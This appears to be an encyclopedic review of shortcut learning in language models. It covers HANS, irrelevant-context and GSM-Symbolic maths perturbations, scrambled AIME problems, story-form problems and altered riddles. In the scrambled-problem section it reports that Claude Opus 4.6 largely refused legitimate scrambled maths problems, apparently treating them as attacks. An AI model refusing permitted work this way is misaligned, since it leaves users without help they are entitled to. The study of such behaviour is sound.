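# Shortcut heuristics in large language models and their reasoning

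## What a shortcut is, and how language models are trained

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the usual tests but fails when some surface feature of the input no longer goes with the right answer. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the standard account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They had mostly image classifiers in mind, which are neural networks that each learn one task, such as naming the object in a photograph, from labelled examples. The phenomenon is older than their paper and has several names. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behaviour" as terms for the same problem. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to his questioners' faces. Researchers now ask similar questions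 about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. For example, they ask whether a model that answers a maths problem correctly has worked it out or matched its wording to something familiar.

Researchers use the word "shortcut" loosely. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use it for a correlation in the training data that may not hold at test time, whereas Geirhos and colleagues use it for the rule that exploits the correlation. Calling the rule a shortcut and the input feature a cue keeps the two distinct. A cue can predict the answer without determining it, as an essay's length may predict its grade, and a cue can appear in the training data without any model relying on it.

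### A taxonomy of decision rules

A decision rule is any mapping from inputs to outputs. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules by the tests they pass, using the toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

Most possible rules fail even on the training pictures. For example, "answer star whenever the picture contains a white pixel" fails because the moons contain white pixels too. A much smaller set of rules gets the training pictures right, but some of these fit only those pictures and fail on new ones. An extreme case is a lookup table of every training picture and its label. To detect such rules, researchers hold back a random part of the data from training and test on that. This is called a same-distribution test, or an i.i.d. ("independent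 and identically distributed") test, because the held-back items are sampled from the same source in the same way as the training items.

In the toy task, at least three rules pass the same-distribution test. A model could classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The three rules agree on every picture that resembles the training data, so only a shifted test (an out-of-distribution test), whose items differ systematically from the training data, can distinguish them. The pixel-counting rule fails when the objects vary in size, and the location rule fails when stars and moons can appear in any corner. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network on the task, it did very well on the same-distribution test but dropped to random guessing once location no longer predicted the label.

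Using shape still works after both changes, and it is the intended solution, meaning the rule the task's designers wanted the model to use. If P is the distribution of the training data and Q is a shifted distribution, a shortcut is a rule with high accuracy on P and low accuracy on Q, while the intended solution has high accuracy on both.

However, all three rules fit the training pictures equally well, so nothing in the data identifies shape as the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", though people usually have firm expectations. They also say that a good test on shifted data must have a correct answer. White noise is unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, but there is no correct way to classify it.

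The same pattern turns up in practical systems. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the example of a commercial classifier that recognised cows on alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach. In the paper's own experiment, which used wildlife camera images, the error rate was 19% at sites in the training data and 41% at new sites. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems with pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%. A network could identify the hospital system from the scan more than 99.9% of the time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every pneumonia case above the rest, the pneumonia detector scored 0.931 on new scans from those two systems and 0.815 on scans from a third.

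### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to opportunities in the data and to the way a learner combines features.

A shortcut opportunity exists wherever a cue correlates with the label. Some of these correlations are facts about the world, such as cows mostly standing on grass. Others come from how the data was collected. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the example of a photographer's signature that appears only on the pictures of waterbirds. Collecting more photographs would not remove the correlation between cows and grass, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that very large datasets still contain many shortcut opportunities. The X-ray study offers unusually direct evidence that these opportunities matter. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between two hospital systems. When the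 pneumonia rate was the same in both systems, the network performed about as well at an outside hospital as it did in those two systems. When the rate was ten times higher in one system than in the other, the network scored higher on new scans from the two systems, but the gain did not carry over to the outside hospital.

The star and moon pictures contained both shape and location, and the network used location. A classifier needs only some feature that separates the categories and can ignore the rest. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label as an elephant. Elephants do have that texture, but the networks wrongly treat it as enough to identify one. Which feature a network uses depends on its design, the training data, the optimisation procedure and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces.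 A convolutional network, built to detect the same pattern anywhere in an image, would not have taken the location shortcut. The usual loss function for classification does little to drive further learning once a simple predictor works.

*Navigating Shortcuts* argues that a network may adopt a cue that is no easier to learn than the relevant features, for instance because those features are noisier in the data at hand. This is a more careful position than that of Geirhos and colleagues, who come close to saying that networks learn whatever is easiest. The survey also gives a more basic reason for shortcuts, which is that labeled images specify the answer but not how to reach it. It counts next-word prediction, the basic training task of language models, among the tasks with this gap.

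### Two results from before chatbots

Two studies from 2019, now mainly of historical interest, introduced the idea to language research. Both examined BERT, a Google language model that researchers first trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on labelled examples of a single task.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by parsing the passive, or by assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its own words. But the word-overlap rule would also wrongly predict that the premise implies "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence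 pairs, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the premise only, so a model could keep the overlap rule and handle them with a separate rule about "not".

Their test, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half, so a model that uses the rule will fail on the second half. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the word-overlap part of HANS, it scored 95% where the rule was right and 16% where the rule was wrong, with chance at 50%. When a pair merely swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT's accuracy was zero. Crowd workers scored only 76% on HANS (linguists scored 97%), but the crowd workers did about equally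 well on both halves, so the overlap rule probably didn't cause their errors.

BERT's poor results on HANS came mostly from training data that gave it no reason to prefer a better rule, rather than from an inability to learn one. Earlier work had already found that BERT could tell subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, about 8% of its size, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. BERT could have memorised the templates, so they also tested it on sentence types withheld from the added examples. It handled several of these types but got 0% on others, including passives where the implication holds, perhaps because the only passives in the added examples were ones where it does not. The added examples seem to have replaced the broad shortcut partly with an understanding of the construction and partly with narrower shortcuts.

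Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined why BERT did so well on a task about arguments. Its best run reached 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. Each item gives a claim, such as that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and a reason, such as that people can choose not to use it. The model must pick the assumption that links the two: either other search engines do not redirect to Google, or they all do. The score looked too good because picking correctly takes knowledge that the item does not supply, in this example about search engines and monopolies.

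The explanation was the wording of the options. Niven and Kao describe a cue word by its coverage, the share of items in which it occurs in only one of the two options, and its productivity, the share of those items in which that option is correct. With two options, a cue word with a productivity above 50% predicts the answer better than chance. "Not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%, and it was one of many cues. BERT could reach 71% without seeing the claim or the reason. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other option correct, so that every word appeared equally often in right and wrong options. On this balanced test, BERT's best run scored 53% and its average was 50%.

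They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems right for this dataset, though its 1,210 training examples gave BERT little to learn from. A less quoted finding is that BERT relied on the word "not" less than simpler models did and picked up subtler combinations of words. A stronger learner's shortcuts may therefore be harder to detect with a list of obvious cues.

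Scores on HANS have since risen. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report 82% for GPT-4o with no examples in the prompt, compared with 52% for a BERT model they fine-tuned themselves. GPT-4o is a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have long overtaken. HANS has been public since 2019, so contamination, the presence of test items or near copies in the training data, could account for some of the rise. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) searched the training text of two models they had built for eight-token sequences that also appear in HANS, and found almost none. That is reassuring about their models but less so about GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not published its training data.

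### How current language models are trained

BERT learned each of these tasks from one labelled dataset. A current language model goes through several kinds of training, and most people use it without training it further.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the model a very large collection of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its parameters to raise the probability it gives to each next token. This produces a base model, which is generally not yet suited to specific practical uses, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, adds that a base model reproduces the patterns of its training text indiscriminately, including errors, because it was trained only to predict text.

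A base model can learn a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. This in-context learning allows a kind of shortcut that image classifiers did not have. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates the preferences a model brings from its training, such as a leaning towards common label words, from the cues it picks up in the prompt. For example, if only the favourable reviews in the prompt mention flowers, the model may label an unfavourable review favourable because it mentions flowers. Madaan and colleagues found that base models did poorly on most inference tests, including HANS, when the prompt held no examples, and much better with just one. Because examples also show the model what the task is, a low score can result from a lack of examples rather than from a bad rule.

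After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the base model on prompts paired with good responses, so that it follows instructions. Many then train it on preferences. In the standard procedure, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. A language model can also replace the human judges, which is cheaper but can pass on that model's biases.

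The remaining kind of training is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains that a fixed rule sets the reward by comparing the output with a reference answer, and that training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the method, stresses that this training can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes. The sequence of stages varies. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) places reinforcement learning last, aimed either at preferences or at a domain such as maths, while *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work.

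A language model can write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought first, and developers rely heavily on checkable maths and programming problems for that training. If the training checks only the final answer, a sound derivation gets the same reward as one that reaches the right answer by luck or by a shortcut. This is the same gap as in the star and moon task, at a much larger scale.

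In other respects, newer models are a poor match for the older cases. BERT had one training set for sentence inference, a held-out test from the same source, and a task fixed in advance, so HANS was clearly a shifted test. GPT-4o learned from all kinds of text and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, first received the inference task in a prompt, so it is much harder to say what HANS is shifted from. A rule such as "a problem worded like a famous one has the famous answer" may be right for nearly all the text a model has been trained on but wrong for a problem that a researcher has altered. It is unclear whether a rule learned from such varied training is a shortcut in the old sense or a sensible default that the test was built to defeat.

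## Maths problems with changed numbers or irrelevant statements

School maths problems are convenient for studying shortcuts because each has one right answer, and researchers can rewrite it in ways that leave the answer, or at least the method, unchanged. Such a controlled edit is called a perturbation. If a model solves the original problem but fails the edited one, it may have relied on something in the wording that the edit changed. Many studies that use perturbations start from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that need only the four operations of arithmetic. Its problems rarely include unnecessary information, so a model could do well by following the rule "use every number in the problem".

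### An added sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets, and the solver must work out how many more she should buy to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. The added sentence might be that Jeanne's neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. Using templates, they varied the sentence's topic, the size of its number, and whether the person in it was connected to someone in the problem. The resulting test set, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems, from which they sampled 4,000.

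Shi and colleagues deliberately picked easy problems. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the originals when the prompt included one worked example with its steps written out. With the added sentence, it solved 72%. It solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. That low count partly reflects how strict the test was, since each problem appeared in about 40 versions. A model with an independent 98% chance of solving each version would solve every version of fewer than half of the problems.

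A common error was to use the irrelevant number in the calculation, but some errors did not involve that number. In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. When Shi and colleagues added that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months, Codex answered $96. It had multiplied $8 by 12, as if Maria bought soap every month, and had not used the 10. Accuracy depended more on the topic of the added sentence than on the size of its number. It was 63% when the sentence was on the problem's topic and 81% when it was off topic, whereas the size of the number changed accuracy by only about four points.

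Codex could usually solve the edited problems, though not reliably. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers to each problem, at least one was right 99.7% of the time, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 72% to 88%. The irrelevant material seems to mislead the model only some of the time, since a model that always applied a "use every number" rule would not produce these results.

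### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made a broader set of edits, and their paper became a standard reference for the claim that language models do not reason. They turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates, replacing the names and numbers with variables and adding conditions to keep the answers sensible (for example, a number of people must be whole). They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 versions of the same 100-question test, or 5,000 problems in total. They tested 25 models on these problems, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

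The scores varied from version to version, although the steps needed to solve each problem stayed the same. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on the new versions. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing only the names, which had a fairly small effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the lower scores, since GSM8K has been public for years. Other researchers have tested that idea with newly written problems in the style of GSM8K. But the strongest models' scores hardly changed. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions.

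With only 100 original questions, drops of a few points may be due to chance. Ivanova and colleagues argued that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used the wrong significance test, because it did not allow for two datasets. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the results are not significant on their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that anyone who understands a problem will solve it whatever the characters are called, so a model that solves the original and fails a renamed copy does not understand it. This is a fair point about single problems, but it doesn't explain why scores on the originals would be higher on average. It also sets a standard that people may not meet. Mirzadeh and colleagues partly accept this, saying that human scores vary too, though they believe only very slightly.

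*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) is the most thorough check. They reran 20 of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) on the same problems and analysed the results with a method that accounts for the shared templates.

Answers to problems from one template are not independent. If a problem is hard for a model, most of its 50 variants will be hard too. In the extreme case, where a model solves either all 50 variants of a problem or none of them, its 5,000 answers contain no more information about its ability than 100 answers would. An analysis that treats them as 5,000 separate results will make the average look much more precise than it is. Długosz and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects model of the form

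log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. The term u varies by template and represents how hard each template is for the language model. The quantity of interest is b, the effect of being a variant after adjusting for that difficulty. Repeating the fit 2,000 times on random resamples of whole templates showed how uncertain b was.

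Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, meaning that b was far enough from zero to pass the usual 5% threshold. With 20 models tested, however, some may pass by luck. After a correction for this, the change remained significant only for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, which fell from 60% to 40%.

The other models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and with 100 originals a real drop of several points can easily miss the threshold. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell by seven points and narrowly missed it. However, the 19 drops are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to be easier than their variants, nearly every model will score lower on the variants, whether or not it uses a shortcut.

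Długosz and colleagues found that the originals may be easier partly because the variants contain larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase much, and had shown that Gemma2-9B was very accurate at arithmetic with numbers of that size. It got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But errors add up over several steps, and on a problem with four calculations that difference alone would lower accuracy by about two percentage points. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, four of the eight significant effects were no longer significant. Making more mistakes with larger numbers is a weakness in arithmetic rather than a shortcut.

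Długosz and colleagues also gave the eight affected models four other prompt formats. One reworded the worked examples, one laid them out under headings such as "Given" and "To find", and two asked for a Python program that would compute the answer. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant under any of the four. The reasons are unclear and probably differ between models. Phi-2, which was not one of the five, still scored lower on the variants in both ordinary-language formats, but the drop disappeared when a program did the calculations, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic. Gemma-2-9B, which was one of the five, doesn't seem to have had trouble with the numbers, because its score on the variants rose from 61% to 71% under the headings format, almost level with its score on the originals. They suspect that the original format had triggered patterns learned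 in training. We can conclude little from the missing effect in Llama-3-8B, because in the two ordinary-language formats it left many answers empty and scored below 22% on both originals and variants.

Some of the original figures are also doubtful. *GSM-Symbolic* reports exactly the same average and spread for several base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which is unlikely for two different models. For example, it reports an average of 74.6% on the variants for both versions of Llama3-8B, whereas Długosz and colleagues measured 47.4% for one and 69.9% for the other.

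The evidence from changed names and numbers is therefore weak. It is compatible with some memorisation, particularly in small models from 2024, but it can't support a general claim about how language models solve problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant statements to their problems, which had much larger effects. Długosz and colleagues did not test these statements.

### Statements that only look relevant

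Mirzadeh and colleagues added both irrelevant and relevant clauses to maths problems. The relevant clauses change the answer and require more work. For example, in a problem about the cost of a phone call, the price per minute falls after 10 minutes. A harder version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes, and an even harder one also adds a discount on bills over $10. Scores fell as the relevant clauses accumulated, but this may simply be because the problems were harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of pattern matching because scores fell faster than the number of steps rose. They also say that a clause does not always add exactly one step, which makes the comparison loose.

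Other problems add a distractor clause, a statement that doesn't affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote theirs to look relevant. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The task is to find how many kiwis he has. The smaller ones still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

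The table shows the percentage of problems that six of the models solved in each condition, according to Mirzadeh and colleagues.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two further relevant clauses | Distractor clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27B (instruction-tuned) | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
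| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 65%", is in percentage points and comes from Phi-3-mini, which solved 83.7% of the full GSM8K test. Disputes over significance tests could not explain away a drop that large, or GPT-4o's drop of 32 points. The last two columns show that o1-preview's score did not fall when problems had two more relevant clauses, but fell 15 points when they had one irrelevant clause. Greater length or difficulty alone therefore does not explain its trouble with the distractors.

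According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, models tend to turn statements into operations without regard to what they mean. For example, they turn a mention of a discount into a multiplication. This works in ordinary textbook problems, where a discount is meant to be applied and a phrase such as "five of them were smaller" usually leads to a subtraction, so it is plausibly a shortcut cued by the wording. Models don't always do this, since even Phi-3-mini solved some of the problems with irrelevant statements and o1-preview solved most of them.

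Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to fix the failures with better worked examples. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question, with different numbers and no distractor, so the model only had to repeat the steps. This made no real difference for Llama-3-8B. In another, the eight examples were different questions with distractors, each solved correctly. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

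Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as evidence of a deeper flaw than bad prompting. They propose that models copy reasoning steps seen in training, but the first experiment fits poorly with that explanation. A model that was good at copying steps would have done very well with eight copies of the right ones in its prompt. The result fits better with a strong habit of using whatever the problem states, which the examples were not enough to override. However, some models that were weaker on ordinary GSM8K problems did much better once they had seen the solved versions. In the earlier study by Shi and colleagues, a single worked example containing an irrelevant sentence raised Codex's accuracy from 72% to 77%. The irrelevant sentences in that study had less to do with the question, which may have made it easier to apply what the example showed.

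Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from these results that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning". That goes well beyond the evidence, even if "genuine reasoning" is the right thing to ask about. The results are good evidence that the models of 2024 were often misled by irrelevant statements, but much weaker evidence that they depended on familiar names and numbers. Neither finding shows how the models solved the problems they got right.

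### Would a person assume that the statement matters?

People usually mention details for a reason, especially in exam questions. A student who reads that five kiwis were small may suppose that they should be left out. On this view, the question is badly written, and the distractor tests penalise models for reasonably assuming that the detail matters.

Whether the objection holds depends on the problem. In one, a café sells sourdough loaves at $9 and muffins at $3. The question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins, if the buyers plan to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items and answered $39. This misreading is understandable because the "if" suggests that the donation is part of the question.

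Another problem lists the prices of some school supplies, which come to $291, and asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". o1-preview reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90, although its own working gives that figure as the total at last year's prices. No reading of the question makes that the amount to pay now. Even a reader who took the listed prices to be last year's would conclude that Liam owes more than $291. The kiwi problem is an intermediate case, because the word "but" hints at an exception, yet nothing suggests that Oliver threw the small kiwis away.

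Shi and colleagues also added an instruction to the prompt saying that the model should feel free to ignore irrelevant information. If the models had used the extra sentence only because its presence in the prompt implied that it mattered, this instruction should have stopped them from using it. It raised Codex's accuracy from 72% to 78%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant sentences. A second OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, also recovered about a quarter. Models of that period did not always follow instructions well, so the share of the loss explained this way could be larger. But even off-topic sentences lowered Codex's accuracy from 95% to 81%. One template for these sentences gave somebody's shoe size, which few readers would think affects the number of fairground tickets to buy.

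Giving people the same problems, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS, could settle the matter, but Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models only with an imagined grade-school student. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems. The objection probably explains some of the errors on the distractor problems, and more of them where the distractor is part of the question itself, but it doesn't explain answers that make no sense however the problem is read.

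### Newer models on the same problems

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used a language model to edit the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic* in seven ways, at five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the edits, for example because they changed the problem's meaning, leaving 4,473. One kind of edit adds irrelevant sentences on the problem's topic, which are more numerous or better disguised at higher levels.

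Adding irrelevant sentences barely changed the scores of three of the four models. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solved 98% of the unedited problems and scored 97% with irrelevant sentences, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily edited problems. Google's gemini-2.5-flash stayed at about 94%, and phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model and the weakest of the four, stayed at about 73%. But gpt-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%, and even the mildest level of irrelevant material cut its accuracy to less than four-fifths of its normal score. General ability alone therefore doesn't explain resistance to distraction, although the two strongest models both had it.

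Golsefid wrote new sentences instead of using the original distractor clauses, and the new ones may be easier to ignore, so o4-mini may not have overcome the problem that Mirzadeh and colleagues found. GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested on both, lost 38 points with the clauses of Mirzadeh and colleagues and 21 with Golsefid's sentences, though the prompts and scoring also differed. Even so, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, both from 2025, lost almost nothing. The broad claim that language models cannot tell relevant from irrelevant information no longer holds for simple arithmetic problems.

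In another part of the study, even the stronger models failed on some problems that had no answer. Golsefid created these by rewriting other problems, and counted how often each model refused or pointed out the fault. When essential information was missing, all four did so at least 92% of the time. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini did so only 7% to 8% of the time, and otherwise carried out the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi4-mini refused or pointed out the fault in 47% of cases.

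Golsefid had told the models to finish with a number, which must have encouraged them to produce one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same instruction did not stop them from objecting when information was missing. A model that is only trying to calculate can't finish if a quantity is missing, but it can if the premise is impossible and all the numbers are there. Reporting whatever answer the numbers give works for textbook problems but not for these. This looks like the same habit that the distractor clauses exposed, in a form that better arithmetic and longer reasoning do not correct. The evidence comes from one study that used a language model as the judge, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

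### Harder problems in unfamiliar forms

Problems at the level of GSM8K are now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, so some researchers edit competition problems instead. They often use problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of 60 AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the order of the words, wrote the problem back and forth across a grid, or alternated its words with those of a second problem. In nearly all cases, the prompt explained the scrambling and told the model to undo it before solving the problem. On average, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to answer. They guess that its safety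 training made it treat scrambled text as an attack. Some open-weight models lost about half of their accuracy.

Much of the loss in accuracy can be explained by difficulty decoding scrambled text, which is a simpler explanation than Golikov and colleagues' view that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text. Decoding is a different skill from ignoring a misleading cue, and an edit that breaks words into single letters takes away the tokens that a model normally works with. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text snaked horizontally and 65% when it snaked vertically, a difference that no mathematical shortcut would produce. The open-weight models also handled milder edits fairly well, such as the insertion of "not not" before adjectives and numbers. Their low scores on the other edits are therefore weak evidence of how they solve a problem once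 they have read it.

Golikov and colleagues recognised this difficulty and ran a second experiment with no scrambling. They put several ordinary problems into one prompt, asked the models to solve them all, and scored only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on the last problem as the number of earlier ones grew, while the commercial models held up better. This comes closer to testing irrelevant material, because the earlier problems and the model's working on them have no bearing on the last answer. But this material also contains no cue that normally predicts the right answer, so the decline seems to reflect a limit on handling long texts rather than a shortcut.

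A more natural way to disguise a problem is to tell it as a story. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with problems from AIME and MATH-500, another standard set, and tested 61 models. In their first version, the story only replaces the abstract setting. For example, three unknown integers become the outputs of three components in an energy system. In the second version, made only for the AIME problems, the story also hides some of the conditions behind small puzzles. For example, a model might have to work out that there are 25 indicator lights from the fact that they can form exactly 300 different pairs.

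Scores fell by 13 points on average in the first version. In the second, they fell by 34 points for open-weight models and 20 for commercial ones. GPT-5 scored 90% on the 2025 problems, 80% on the first version of them and 67% on the second. But each AIME year has only 30 problems, and the commercial models attempted each one once, so the drop from 90% to 80% is a difference of three problems. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the errors of three other models, and it classed about 80% as mistakes in translating the story into mathematics. In one story, a gear must not exceed six rotations per minute, and the model did not infer that each rotation must take at least 10 seconds.

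The hidden puzzles make the second version harder for anyone, so a lower score on it doesn't show that a model relied on a shortcut. The first version is the better test, provided that each story is equivalent to the original problem. Cao and colleagues had three experts check this, but at least one of their published stories is faulty. The original problem counts triples of positive integers up to and including 729. The second version of the story says that the drones' step counts must remain "below" a threshold that works out to 729. Taken literally, this excludes 729 and changes the final answer. If other stories contain similar errors, models that read them correctly will lose marks.

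A training experiment gives better evidence that the form of a problem matters in itself. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-14B in several ways. After training on ordinary problems alone, it solved 50% of the 2024 originals and 39% of the plain stories. After the same number of training steps on a mixture of ordinary problems and stories, it solved 57% and 53%, so the gap shrank from 11 points to 4. On the 2025 problems the gap shrank less, from about 17 points to 13. Practice with other stories should not have closed so much of the gap if the stories were only harder or badly worded. Evidently, part of the difficulty was that the model had learned mathematics from problems that already looked like mathematics. BERT's failure on HANS similarly shrank when researchers added the missing kind of example to the training data.

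## Familiar puzzles altered so that the usual answer is wrong

Most of the edits described so far leave the solution method unchanged. Other researchers keep a well-known puzzle recognizable but change a detail that determines its answer, often making the puzzle much easier. A model should do well on the altered version if it works from the stated facts, but will tend to give the old answer if it relies on the puzzle's resemblance to the original.

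With altered puzzles, researchers can predict both that a model will fail and which wrong answer it will give. A wrong answer to a longer or scrambled problem can have many causes, but difficulty is a poor explanation when a model answers an easy altered puzzle with the original's famous answer. The error could also come from bad wording in the altered puzzle, or from the model treating the puzzle as a mistyped version of the original.

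### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and rewrote each one so that it no longer needs a trick. In their main example, a cowboy arrives on a Friday, spends three days in town and leaves on Friday. Three days after Friday is Monday, so the solver has to work out that "Friday" is the horse's name. In the altered version, the cowboy rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings in a horse named Friday has responded to the form of the riddle.

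Nine models were asked each of the 60 questions ten times and told to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another language model marked the answers and classed each explanation as literal or inventive (using wordplay, double meanings or similar tricks). It agreed closely with a human marker on a sample of 240 answers. The marking was lenient and allowed some unintended answers that were logically possible. For example, the test's version of the cowboy pair changes Friday to Sunday and the stay to one night, but a model could still be marked correct for saying that Sunday was the horse and Monday was the day.

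On average, the nine models solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, and every model did worse on the altered ones. As predicted, most of their errors on the altered riddles (90.8%) came with an inventive explanation. The table shows the percentage of riddles each model solved and the percentage of real riddles it could recite almost word for word.

| Model | Recited | Real riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
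|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the real riddles but worst on the altered ones, where it scored below the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Greater ability alone therefore doesn't remove the problem. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both kinds, so language models can avoid it.

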